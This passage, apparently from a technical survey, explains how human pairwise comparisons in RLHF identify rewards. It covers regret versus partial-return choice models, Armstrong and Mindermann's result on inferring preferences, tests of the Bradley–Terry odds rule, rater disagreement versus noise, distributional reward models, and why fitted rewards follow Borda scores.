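Knox and colleagues call a choice model identifiable if unlimited comparisons of all equal-length segments determine which policies are optimal. This is a weaker requirement than identifying the reward itself. The regret model meets it because optimal segments have zero regret and all others have more, so the segments that no other segment beats are exactly the optimal ones. Together they contain every optimal action in every state, and those actions define the optimal policies. The argument holds with or without noise in the choices. The comparisons still don't determine the whole reward, since potential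 shaping leaves every regret unchanged.

Partial return fails the same test in three situations.

- The choices are noiseless. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a risky one wins some amount or loses 10 with equal probability. The gamble is worth taking if the win is 11 and not if it is 9, yet in both cases the rater ranks winning above safety and safety above losing. A rater who judges by regret would prefer both outcomes of the gamble to safety in the first case, and safety to both in the second.
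- Episodes can end sooner or later. Raising the reward per move from −1 to +1 changes no comparison of equal-length segments, with or without noise, but it makes the best policy one that never reaches the destination. (In a task that never ends, with γ below 1, the same constant would be harmless potential shaping.)
- Segments have one step. The discount factor then plays no part in the choices, so they cannot reveal how much the rater cares about later rewards.

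### The delivery experiment

To see which account fits people better, Knox and colleagues recruited 143 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The workers learned to drive a delivery van on a grid. The researchers explained the rewards as money, with +50 for reaching the destination, −50 for hitting a sheep, −1 for an ordinary move, and small additional amounts for brick roads, roadblocks and coins. Each worker then judged 40 to 50 pairs of three-move segments. The researchers discarded 58 people who did badly on a comprehension test and 35 who at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. That left 50 people and 1,812 judgments.

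Each model's score is the average negative log-probability it gave to held-out judgments, so lower is better. A model that gives each option a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69. The partial-return model scored 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, raters' choices also varied with the change in V* over a segment, which the partial-return model cannot explain.

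Regret predicts people's judgments better than partial return does, but neither model predicts them well. Roughly speaking, partial return gave the judgment people made a probability of 0.54, and regret gave it 0.56. A more flexible model, which weights each part of the regret formula separately, scored 0.548. It weighted the value of the last state almost as heavily as the collected reward, and the value of the first state about half as heavily, so people seem to have partly ignored how good the van's starting position was. The researchers chose many of the pairs because the two models disagree on them, which probably makes the difference look larger than it would on ordinary pairs.

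Assuming the wrong choice model led to worse driving when the team learned rewards from the judgments. In the first batch, both segments of a pair always had the same number of moves before any ending. Rewards learned from these pairs under the partial-return model produced driving worse than random moves, while those learned under the regret model produced near-optimal driving. The team then added pairs in which only one segment ended the episode, or the two ended it at different times. With the full dataset, both models led to near-optimal driving, though the regret model did so more often from small samples. The unidentified constant was evidently responsible for much of the partial-return model's earlier failure, since better-chosen pairs improved its results without any change to the model.

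The regret account requires raters to know what the best behavior would have been. *SP3O* (2026) objects that this means understanding all the dynamics of the environment, and proposes a model between the two accounts that adds a term for future value to the collected reward. The accounts mostly agree for a chatbot's single reply, but they differ for agents that take many steps, where a rater may see work that is going well and has not yet achieved anything.

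### How one account of choice can pass for another

Knox and colleagues could compare the two accounts because they had told the raters what the reward was. With an unknown reward, the comparisons alone could not have ruled out partial return. Regret is a sum over steps, so the negative of each step's regret can serve as a reward. In the corridor, this reward is 0 for each move toward the destination and −2 for each move away. A rater who judges by partial return under this reward makes every choice with the same probability as a rater who judges by regret under a reward of −1 per move.

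An analyst who wrongly assumes partial return would therefore learn rewards of 0 and −2 when the true rewards are −1 and −1. This may do no harm while the corridor stays the same, because the same moves are optimal. But the learned reward encodes the corridor's original layout, so if someone moves the destination to the other end, a van following the learned reward would drive the wrong way, while one following the true reward would still get there. If the segments have equal lengths, adding 3 to every move fits the comparisons just as well. The rewards then become 3 and 1, and the van can keep collecting reward by driving back and forth forever.

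### Why behavior alone cannot separate reward from error

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general result. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behavior and includes every bias and mistake. An observer knows the person's policy perfectly in all situations and tries to infer which planner and reward produced it.

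Without further assumptions, a person's behavior rules out no reward, because for any reward there is a planner that ignores its input and outputs the observed policy. Watching the person in more environments does not help, because such a planner can reproduce their behavior there too. For any policy a machine adopts on the person's behalf, some reward that fits the behavior gives that policy at least half of the largest possible regret.

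Any dataset fits some absurd hypotheses, and scientists normally discard them by preferring simple explanations. Most of the paper is about why that preference fails here. It measures the simplicity of a planner–reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that generates it.

1. Any pair that fits yields the policy in one short step, by applying the planner to the reward. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
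2. Three absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the policy. One has a reward of zero everywhere and a planner that ignores it. Another has a planner that always grabs the highest immediate reward, and a reward of 1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for anything else, so the person never makes a mistake. The last one reverses the signs of both, so the person does the worst possible thing every time. By step 1, all three are close to the simplest pairs there are.
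3. Every sensible pair has a negative twin. Flip the sign of the reward, and let the planner flip it back before doing what it did before. This adds almost nothing to the program, so simplicity cannot establish whether the person wants something or its opposite.
4. The sensible pair is probably a good deal more complex than the absurd ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. A full account of their errors has to specify how strong this effect is, and why it is stronger for chocolate than for wine. It also has to settle what counts as an error, on which people disagree.

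Step 4 is a conjecture, as Armstrong and Mindermann say. If it is wrong, simplicity no longer favors the absurd pairs, but the negative twin remains.

The measure of simplicity is open to dispute because program length depends on the programming language, and in a language built for the purpose the sensible pair could be a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this but reply that any reasonable language can express operations like "flip the sign" briefly. Occam's razor still fails to single out the sensible pair if running time is counted as well as length. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three absurd pairs, but a combination that uses one absurd pair in some situations and another in the rest could still meet the requirement.

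A reward and its negative can also explain the same choices in the Bradley–Terry model. Reversing the signs of both the reward difference and the temperature leaves every win rate unchanged, and a negative temperature describes a rater who tends to pick the worse response. Such a rater is implausible, but no number of labels can rule one out, so even the sign of a learned reward comes from assuming that people tend to pick the better response.

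### Testing the assumptions about choice

People work out what others want, and they often agree about it. From this, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that, beyond simplicity, humans share assumptions about which desires are likely and what roughly rational behavior looks like. They call these "normative assumptions" and consider them unavoidable.

We would still need assumptions even if we could look inside the person. Suppose Alice holds a full house at poker and calls instead of folding. She may want money and be judging the odds by her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think from his confident play that his hand is better. If we could read her decision procedure, we could see which estimate she used and whether she called because she expected to win or to lose. But we would have to know what the variables in the procedure stand for, and nobody has labeled them in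 a human brain.

The common assumption is that people are noisily rational, choosing better options more often, with logistic noise. This rules out the negation of the true reward. How wrong the assumption can be before the learned reward becomes useless depends on the kind of error. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) characterizes exactly which errors this model tolerates when the data are demonstrations. It tolerates a wrong temperature, because the learned reward still ranks policies correctly. Assuming the wrong kind of irrationality is worse. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared inference under the true model of a person with inference under noisy rationality, in random decision problems and a driving environment. Noisy rationality did very badly, for instance when the person was short-sighted. Assuming a slightly wrong form of short-sightedness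 still did much better.

Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that tiny biases chosen by an adversary can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also prove that, under further conditions, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person.

The logistic curve shows how both can be true. If the assumed model is off by less than 0.001, so that a win rate of 0.999 is mistaken for 0.9999, the inferred reward difference rises from 6.9 to 9.2. This difference grows without limit as the rate approaches 1. But if all rates lie between 0.1 and 0.9, an error of 0.01 changes the inferred difference by at most about 0.11.

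This result helps anyone who already has a nearly correct model of raters. It doesn't resolve Armstrong and Mindermann's objection, because comparisons can't establish that a model is nearly correct. For example, the negative twin predicts every choice perfectly even though it reverses the sign of the reward.

One advantage of pairwise comparisons over most other behavior is that the analyst knows what the options were. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies what happens when the options are unclear, as when a robot sees someone buy peanuts without knowing what else the shop had. In the worst case the robot concludes the opposite of the truth, though some mistakes about the options provably make no difference on average. Part of this problem returns if raters judge by regret, because their verdict then depends on the best thing they think the agent could have done.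 A rater who believes in a shortcut that doesn't exist will mark down a good route.

A more promising approach is to test the choice model where the reward is known, as in the delivery game, and then apply it where the reward is unknown. This assumes people choose by the same rule in both settings. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt that assumption. In the delivery game, the researchers showed some participants each segment's partial return and others its regret, without telling anyone to use the number. Participants' choices became significantly more consistent with the number they saw, so the rule that raters follow depends partly on the interface.

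Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose training raters to follow the choice model when it does not fit them. In groups of ten, people trained to judge by either partial return or regret followed that quantity more closely than an untrained group. Training in regret also led to better learned rewards, while training in partial return led to comparatively poor ones. The study then tested whether training in the delivery game affected how people judged a different game with different rewards. The effect of training in partial return carried over, but the effect of training in regret did not, even though the regret model has the better identifiability guarantee. This may have been because participants were tired, since those trained in regret reported more trouble concentrating.

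## Telling noise from lasting disagreement between raters

Suppose a thousand raters compare two responses and the vote splits evenly. They may all find the choice close and decide differently from one day to the next. Half may firmly prefer one response and half the other. Or none of them may have a preference, and they chose only because the interface required it. A developer would probably collect more labels in the first case, give different users different answers in the second, and ask users what they wanted in the third.

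Fitting a single reward function assumes that raters have no lasting disagreement. With three or more responses to the same prompt, an analyst can at least check whether one reward function could have produced the votes.

### Checking three win rates against each other

Under the Bradley–Terry model odds multiply, so for any three responses

odds(1 over 2) × odds(2 over 3) = odds(1 over 3).

Hamilton and colleagues trace this rule to a 1955 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. They also give an equivalent version, that the cycle "1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, 3 beats 1" is as likely as its reverse. The rule also implies the model. If each response's reward is defined as the logarithm of its odds of beating response 3, then by the rule, the log-odds between any other two responses equal the difference between their rewards, which is the Bradley–Terry formula. So if raters have compared every pair,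 checking the rule on every triple is a complete test of the model. *The Bradley–Terry condition is L1–testable* (2016) calls this the balanced triangle condition.

A mixture of two rater types usually fails the test. One example is an equal mix of two types whose rewards for the three responses are (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 3).

| Pair | Type 1 | Type 2 | All raters | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 over 2 | 0.731 | 0.500 | 0.616 | 1.60 |
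| 2 over 3 | 0.731 | 0.047 | 0.389 | 0.64 |
| 1 over 3 | 0.881 | 0.047 | 0.464 | 0.87 |

The first two odds multiply to about 1.02, but the direct odds are 0.87. The rule holds within each type but fails for the population, because the population's win rate is an average of probabilities, and the odds of an average don't multiply. An analyst using the first two pairs would predict the wrong winner, expecting response 1 to beat response 3 in 50.5% of comparisons when it wins 46.4%. Detecting a discrepancy this small at two standard errors from zero would take about 1,850 labels on each pair.

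Votes can pass the test even when raters consistently disagree. Suppose half the raters have rewards of (2, 1, 0) for three responses and the other half have (−2, −1, 0). If the first group chooses one response over another with probability p, the second group chooses it with probability 1 − p, so every win rate is 0.50 and all the odds are 1. A reward that is the same for all three responses fits these votes perfectly. This happens with any number of responses and any strength of preference, as long as the two groups are equally large and have opposite rewards.

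Often a dataset can't be used to test whether a single set of rewards fits the raters' choices. If each prompt comes with only two responses, the dataset contains no triples to check. The test is also impossible if the compared pairs form a chain, because some set of rewards will fit whatever the win rates are.

### What else breaks the odds rule

Failing the test also does not establish that the raters differ. A single rater with normal errors, as in Thurstone's model, fails it because the test requires odds to multiply, as they do under the logistic link, whereas under the normal link the normal scores of the choice probabilities add.

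Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, developed a test that works for either link and for many options at once. They fit rewards to half of the comparisons, then use the other half to estimate the squared distance between the actual win rates and the fitted ones, summed over all pairs. They reject the model if this estimate exceeds the 95th percentile of the estimates from data simulated under the model. With n options and k comparisons of every pair, the smallest typical error in a win rate that any test can reliably detect is proportional to 1/√(nk), so halving it with the same options takes four times as many comparisons.

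Makur and Singh applied the test to votes from the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. For small groups of the most frequently compared language models, about 10% of random splits of the votes gave a distance above the threshold. With 21 models, about 60% did. Some of this increase may occur because the test is more sensitive with more options. They also counted votes separately by which language model's answer was shown first, so a tendency among raters to favor the first answer would also count as evidence against the statistical model being tested.

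In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between two versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as their Bradley–Terry scores predicted. The figure was 1.26 for different sizes of one generation and 1.12 for models from the same lab. They attribute this to people comparing near-copies on the few details that differ, which can happen without any disagreement between raters. In Thurstone's terms, the errors in judging two similar answers are correlated, so they partly cancel and make the verdict clearer.

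Leaderboard votes also combine many prompts. If one chatbot is better at code and another at poetry, averaging over prompts breaks the odds rule just as averaging over raters does, even if every rater has the same tastes. Bakshi and colleagues saw a sign of this when they gave language-model judges three answers to choose from. When they pooled the choices over prompts, a near-copy took votes mostly from the answer it resembled, but this effect was weaker within a single prompt.

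The size of the failure can be useful even when its cause is unclear. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, add up the log-odds around a triangle and call the sum its curl, which is zero for a single Bradley–Terry reward. In the example above, the curl is 0.47 − 0.45 + 0.14 = 0.16. They split the log-odds of all pairs into a part that comes from one set of scores and a cyclic part. They note that earlier work has explained such cycles by a mixture of people with different rankings and by attributes of the particular match-up. Their method estimates how much of the cyclic part can be explained by recorded attributes of the match-ups. The rest could still come from rater types or from unrecorded attributes.

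### Three populations behind an even vote

Saravanan and colleagues avoid choice models altogether and ask what the votes on a single pair can reveal. Code a choice of a as +1, a choice of b as −1, and a judgment with no strict preference as 0. Three quantities then describe the population:

- M, the average of these codes over all raters and judgments;
- V, the lasting disagreement, which is again the variance across raters of each rater's own average;
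- N, the share of judgments with no strict preference, whether because the rater sees a tie, would rather not answer, or can't compare the two.

If the interface demands a choice, Saravanan and colleagues assume that a rater with no preference flips a fair coin. The win rate of a is then (1 + M)/2, so anonymous votes determine M. They leave V and N free to take any values, zero or above, that satisfy

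N ≤ 1 − |M| and V ≤ 1 − N − M².

The first limit holds because a rater who has no preference in a share n of judgments has an average between −(1 − n) and 1 − n. The second holds because the square of a number between −1 and 1 is never larger than its absolute value, so the average of the raters' squared averages, which equals V + M², can't exceed 1 − N. Saravanan and colleagues also construct a population for every combination within these limits, so the limits can't be tightened.

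With a win rate of 0.60, M is 0.2, and N can be anything up to 0.8. When N is 0.8, 20% of raters always choose a and the other 80% choose either option with equal probability, which gives a win rate of 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.60.

With an even vote, M is 0, and the three populations from the beginning of this discussion sit at the corners of the permitted region:

| Population | V | N | Win rate | Same rater, asked twice, agrees | Abstentions, if allowed |
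|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All alike, choosing noisily | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm camps of equal size | 1 | 0 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The last two columns show what an analyst would have to collect to distinguish them.

### Asking twice and allowing abstention

When two choices are coded as +1 or −1, the chance that they differ is half of one minus their average product. For two different raters, picked independently, the average product is M². For two judgments by the same rater, it is M² + V, because that rater's own leaning affects both. Subtracting one chance from the other gives the identity

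disagreement between raters − disagreement within a rater = V/2.

The two populations with a win rate of 0.60 illustrate this. In population 1, everyone slightly prefers a, and a rater who judges the pair twice gives the same answer with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. In population 2, a majority of 70% chooses a with probability 0.854, and the remaining 30% choose it with probability 0.007. The probability of the same answer twice is 0.75 for someone in the majority and 0.99 for someone in the minority, or about 0.82 overall. Raters therefore disagree with themselves 48% of the time in population 1 and about 18% of the time in population 2. Two different raters disagree 48% of the time in both. The difference between these rates is 0 in population 1 and 0.30 in population 2, half of their V values of 0 and 0.60. A modest set of repeated judgments can thus distinguish two populations that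 would look identical in any number of anonymous votes.

Repeats alone can't separate noise from indifference, since a coin flip and a noisy choice between equally good responses look the same however often they recur. Offering raters a "no preference" button solves this, because the share who press it is N. Abstentions don't reveal V, so measuring all three quantities requires both repeats and abstentions. Saravanan and colleagues simulated the three kinds of population with matching win rates and tried to pick the right response to each. Anonymous votes did about as well as guessing, and only repeats and abstentions together identified all three. The simulated raters obeyed the model's assumptions, so this checks the mathematics but provides little evidence about real people.

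Suppose instead that 60% of raters have no preference and always pick the longer answer, while the other 40% are evenly divided. The longer answer wins 80% of the votes even though M is 0, and forced choices no longer determine even the average preference. As Saravanan and colleagues point out, having indifferent raters flip a fair coin is therefore a best case for forced choice.

The identity for repeats also assumes that the two judgments are independent apart from the rater's lasting leaning. A rater who remembers the first answer and repeats it will look more settled than they are. Mood and fatigue also matter because, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues, the same rater may judge differently under different conditions. The identity counts the effect of fatigue as a lasting preference if both judgments fall in the same tired hour, and as noise if they fall on different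 days.

An abstention (N) can mean that the rater considers the two responses tied, refuses to choose, or can't compare them. These cases may call for different actions. A developer can choose either response after a tie, but may need to ask a new question if the rater didn't understand the task.

### Raters with no settled preference

Survey researchers have known of something like the third population for decades. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. In later surveys, the distribution of answers shifted sharply when people could say "I don't know."

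Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same behavior in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100. They found 683 cases in which one person had scored two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of them (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person scored the chatbot reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" on three occasions and gave it 10, 50 and 100.

The researchers then classified the 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, the answer and the chatbot were exactly the same. They judged that in 25 cases the person had no real preference, as with the greeting. In 14, the person seemed to have formed a view on the spot. For example, someone gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 points the first time and 54 the second, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later. These proportions don't estimate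 how common indifference is overall, because they cover only judgments already found to be inconsistent and depend on the researchers' reading of the content.

Less consistent raters also tended to give milder judgments. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. The more consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher on average, and removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The limited scale may explain part of this, since someone who rates a very harmful prompt at random will average about 50. Whatever the cause, the inconsistent answers didn't cancel out, and a larger dataset with the same mix of raters would have the same bias.

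How raters read the responses may also help tell noise from lasting disagreement. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) finds that raters who went back and forth between the two responses at least twice were more likely to disagree with others, and interprets this as indecision. Raters who reread the text agreed with others more often. These patterns could help identify pairs worth asking about again, though an undecided rater may still have a weak preference.

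Ghafouri and colleagues also describe a problem that repeated questions can't detect. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each rater gives the same answers as before when asked again, so their difference counts toward V, even though it may not be a difference in values. They might agree completely if the instructions were clearer, in which case giving each of them a different chatbot wouldn't address the cause of their disagreement.

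### Learning a spread of rewards from anonymous votes

Few large datasets contain repeated judgments, so Siththaranjan and colleagues tried to detect hidden differences from ordinary comparisons. In distributional preference learning, a neural network gives each response a range of possible rewards instead of a single number. One version outputs a mean reward r(a) and a spread s(a), and treats the reward as normally distributed. If a rater chose a over b, the loss for that comparison is

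−log Φ( (r(a) − r(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²) ).

Another version divides the reward scale into evenly spaced values and gives each response a probability for every value. To measure how much of the variation the text explains, Siththaranjan and colleagues use

r² = variance of the mean rewards / (variance of the mean rewards + average of the squared spreads),

where the variance and the average are taken over responses. A value near 1 means that responses differ far more from each other than raters, moods or instructions make any one response differ from itself.

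They tested this on a dataset from Anthropic in which the hidden difference was known. Half the comparisons came from raters asked for the more helpful response, and half from raters asked for the less harmful one. Here are the results:

| Training data | r² with mean and spread | r² with evenly spaced values |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

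In both versions, r² was lowest for the combined data, so the method responded to the mixture without any record of which instruction each rater received. But an r² value means little by itself, because 0.53 came from mixed objectives in one version and from a single objective in the other.

The method can't distinguish the three populations because it learns from anonymous votes. Siththaranjan and colleagues define hidden context broadly enough to include a single rater's random errors, so noisier raters would lower r² even if they all wanted the same thing. An analyst who gets an r² of 0.53 on a new dataset can conclude that something besides the text affects the labels, but not whether the cause is conflicting goals or careless work.

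*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that the spreads are not identifiable either. Adding a constant to all the mean rewards, or multiplying all means and spreads by the same positive number, leaves every choice probability in the normal version unchanged. When the researchers trained the model without absolute thresholds to fix the zero and the unit, its learned means and spreads were strongly correlated. Adding thresholds weakened the correlation.

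These two changes don't affect r², but a closely related one does. When raters compare only responses to the same prompt, adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt leaves every win rate the same. Suppose there are two prompts, each with two responses whose mean rewards are 1 and −1, and all the spreads are 1. Then r² is 0.5. Adding 10 to both means for the first prompt raises r² to 0.96. So r² depends partly on how the network and its training happen to set these constants. This makes the table's comparison between datasets weaker evidence than it looks, though it is still informative because the researchers trained the same kind of model on each.

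Even after an analyst fixes the zero and the unit, two responses to a prompt leave two unknowns but provide only one win rate. The votes on one prompt could determine the means and spreads only with at least four responses, since four give six win rates for six unknowns. With fewer, the model has to rely on patterns across prompts. An evenly split vote is the least informative about the spreads, because if the two means are equal, any spreads give a win rate of 0.50. Even a vote between two bitterly divided camps is therefore consistent with spreads close to zero.

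The formula also treats the rewards of a and b as independent, although the same person judges both. Suppose half the raters give a and b rewards of 5 and 4, and the other half give them 1 and 0. With noiseless choices, a wins every vote. But the true means are 3 and 2, each with a spread of 2, and for these values the formula gives a win rate of only 64%. Fitting the unanimous vote requires much smaller spreads relative to the difference in means, even though the raters differ widely on how good each response is.

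A developer can still use the spreads. Siththaranjan and colleagues ranked responses by a cautious score, the level that the reward exceeds with 99% probability. On prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, the model with means and spreads preferred the harmful answer to a safe one in 30.5% of cases without the cautious score and 20.3% with it, with a small loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. For the other version, the rate fell from 32.1% to 13.4% with no loss of accuracy. In the version with means and spreads, the two changes that leave the votes the same also leave this ranking the same, so ranking by the cautious score is safer than reading a spread as the amount of disagreement.

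### What raters disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, took a more direct approach by reading the contested pairs. They used MultiPref, which has four raters per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. Both datasets keep every rater's label. They called a pair diverging if raters favored different responses, leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were diverging, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2.

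The researchers examined 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted ten causes of disagreement into four groups: unclear tasks, style, refusals and errors. Length was the most common cause, contributing to 38% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. For example, when one user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, the raters disagreed on whether a 356-word or a 53-word reply was better. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32% of the pairs respectively, and unclear prompts to 20% and 22%. When a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server," one response described the database software in the first person and the other imitated its command line. In MultiPref, 20% of the pairs involved two refusals that differed in manner. Errors in the responses, which raters can miss or weigh differently, contributed to 14% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24%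 in HelpSteer2.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than 75% of the disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than rater mistakes. The percentages for different causes overlap, because a pair can have several causes. The researchers inferred the causes from the texts without asking the raters, and they agreed with each other only moderately on which causes applied. An unclear prompt is also a questionable example of individual preference, since two raters who read it differently might agree once they knew what the user meant.

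The study provides good evidence that much disagreement has an understandable cause, but much less evidence that the disagreement lasts. A rater who prefers the short answer about necklaces may always like short answers, or may have been in a hurry. More raters per pair wouldn't tell us which, because the chance that two different raters disagree is (1 − M²)/2, which depends only on the win rate. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, the same person rarely judges the same output twice in widely used datasets.

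Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reward models can find contested pairs on their own. Their measure was the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen pair with strongly opposed raters as more divisive than a pair on which raters agree, so guessing scores 0.5. Ordinary reward models, with a small difference in reward taken as a sign of division, scored between 0.40 and 0.49. Distributional preference learning, in the form Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed, scored 0.549 on MultiPref and 0.573 on HelpSteer2, barely better than guessing.

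Two other models did better by using more of what the raters reported. One learned from ties and from whether a preference was slight or significant, allowed for correlation between the two rewards, and scored 0.615 and 0.582. The other learned from each rater's separate scores for the two responses and reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. Even the second model is too unreliable for deciding pair by pair which votes to treat as contested.

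## What a single reward fitted to a mixed population measures

Developers usually fit one reward to the pooled labels without knowing whether their raters disagree. If the raters disagree, normally no single reward reproduces the win rates, but the fitting procedure still returns a reward. Under fairly mild conditions, that reward ranks responses by their Borda score, the average win rate of a response against the others in the dataset. This ranking can differ from the ranking by average reward. It can also change when the developer compares different responses, even if no rater changes their mind.

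### The closest Bradley–Terry model

Siththaranjan and colleagues use a small population in one of their proofs. There are three responses, and given any two, every rater chooses the one with the higher reward.

| Share of raters | Reward of a | Reward of b | Reward of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average reward | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |

Option a beats b in 60% of comparisons and c in 60%, and b beats c in 90%. These win rates break the odds rule, which requires the odds of a over c to equal the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c. That product is 1.5 × 9 = 13.5, but the odds of a over c are 1.5.

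Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data instead of from a model of the raters. Everything the labels contain about preferences is a set of win rates like these, one for each prompt and pair. Standard training minimizes the average over all comparisons of

−p·ln q − (1 − p)·ln(1 − q),

where p is the actual win rate for the pair and q is the win rate implied by the fitted rewards. Apart from a term that does not depend on q, this equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

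p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which is zero when q equals p and grows as they move apart. Training therefore finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the actual win rates, and a pair counts for more the more often raters compared it. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, had already written the training objective in this form, and warned that it could work badly for raters with diverse viewpoints.

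If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the closest model gives a reward of 0.29 to a, 0.44 to b and −0.73 to c.

| Pair | Actual win rate | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 60% | 46.4% |
| a over c | 60% | 73.6% |
| b over c | 90% | 76.4% |

All three fitted rates are wrong, and the fit predicts the wrong winner between a and b. More labels would make these rates more precise without correcting them. Pukdee and colleagues showed this in a simulation by distorting a set of Bradley–Terry win rates in a way that left the closest Bradley–Terry model unchanged. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the fitted rewards approached that model about as well as they did without the distortion. But the win rates they implied were still off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 points for the undistorted data. So the convergence of fitted rewards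 as data accumulate isn't evidence that one reward fits the raters.

Win rates can also fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly for reasons unrelated to what raters want. This can happen when a developer builds artificial pairs by drawing the "chosen" response from a good generator and the "rejected" one from a bad generator. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the two draws are independent given the prompt, the model fits exactly, and a response's reward is the log of the ratio of its probability under the good generator to its probability under the bad one. An answer that makes up 20% of the good generator's output and 10% of the bad one's gets a reward of ln 2, or about 0.69, regardless of what raters think of it. Editing a rejected response to produce the chosen one breaks the independence, which they treat as a warning that the model may not fit.

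### Why the fitted rewards follow the Borda score

The order of the fitted rewards follows from a condition that holds at the best fit. Write n(a, c) for the number of comparisons between a and c. Raising r(a) slightly changes the log-probability of the data at a rate of 1 − q(a, c) for each win of a over c and −q(a, c) for each loss. At the best fit these contributions sum to zero, so for every response a

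Σ n(a, c)·q(a, c) = Σ n(a, c)·p(a, c),

where the sums run over the other responses c. In other words, the fitted model expects each response to win exactly as many comparisons as it did win. In the example, the fitted win rates of a are 46.4% and 73.6%, which average 60%, the same as its actual average. The averages for b (65%) and c (25%) also match.

Now suppose that the two responses in a pair are independent draws from one distribution, in which response c has share D(c). Then n(a, c) is proportional to D(a)·D(c), and dividing by D(a) leaves

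Σ D(c) / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(c)))) = Σ D(c)·p(a, c).

The sums can include a itself, because this adds 0.5 to each side, the probability that a response beats an identical copy. The right side is then the Borda score of a. The left side is the same strictly increasing function of r(a) for every response. One response therefore has a higher fitted reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

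Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this theorem for datasets in which every pair is equally likely. Their proof allows for a penalty on large rewards, which adds another increasing term to the left side. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to any distribution D and to direct preference optimization, where the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one increases with the Borda score.

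Jean-Charles de Borda proposed the score as a voting rule in the 18th century. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns a point for every candidate ranked below it. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if raters choose without noise and every response is equally common, the Borda score of a response is its average percentile in the raters' individual rankings. How strongly a rater prefers one response to another affects the score only through the number of responses the rater ranks between them. In the example, 60% of raters prefer a to b by 7 units, and the fit would be the same if they preferred it by 0.1.

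One simulation tested this effect in training, using options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, every rater's reward equals the option's number. From 0.8 up, half of the raters get a reward of twice the number and the other half get nothing, so the average reward is still the option's number. An option at 0.79 is at the 79th percentile for the first half and the 99th for the second, which gives it a Borda score of 0.89. An option at 0.9 has a higher average reward but a Borda score of 0.5, because it is at the 90th percentile for the first half and ties for last with every other option from 0.8 up for the second. The trained reward closely followed the Borda score and dropped at 0.8, where the average reward keeps rising.

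The theorem assumes that training can set each response's reward independently of the others. Real reward models compute rewards from shared parameters, which can produce worse rankings than Borda's. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2024 result by Luise Ge and colleagues about rewards that are weighted sums of features. In their construction, two responses have almost the same features, and every rater prefers the same one. The weights that best fit all the comparisons still give that response the lower reward, because the other comparisons determine the weights, and those weights happen to favor the slightly different features of the response nobody prefers. The theorem is probably a better guide to neural networks than to these linear models, but it is still an idealization.

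### When the order matches the average reward

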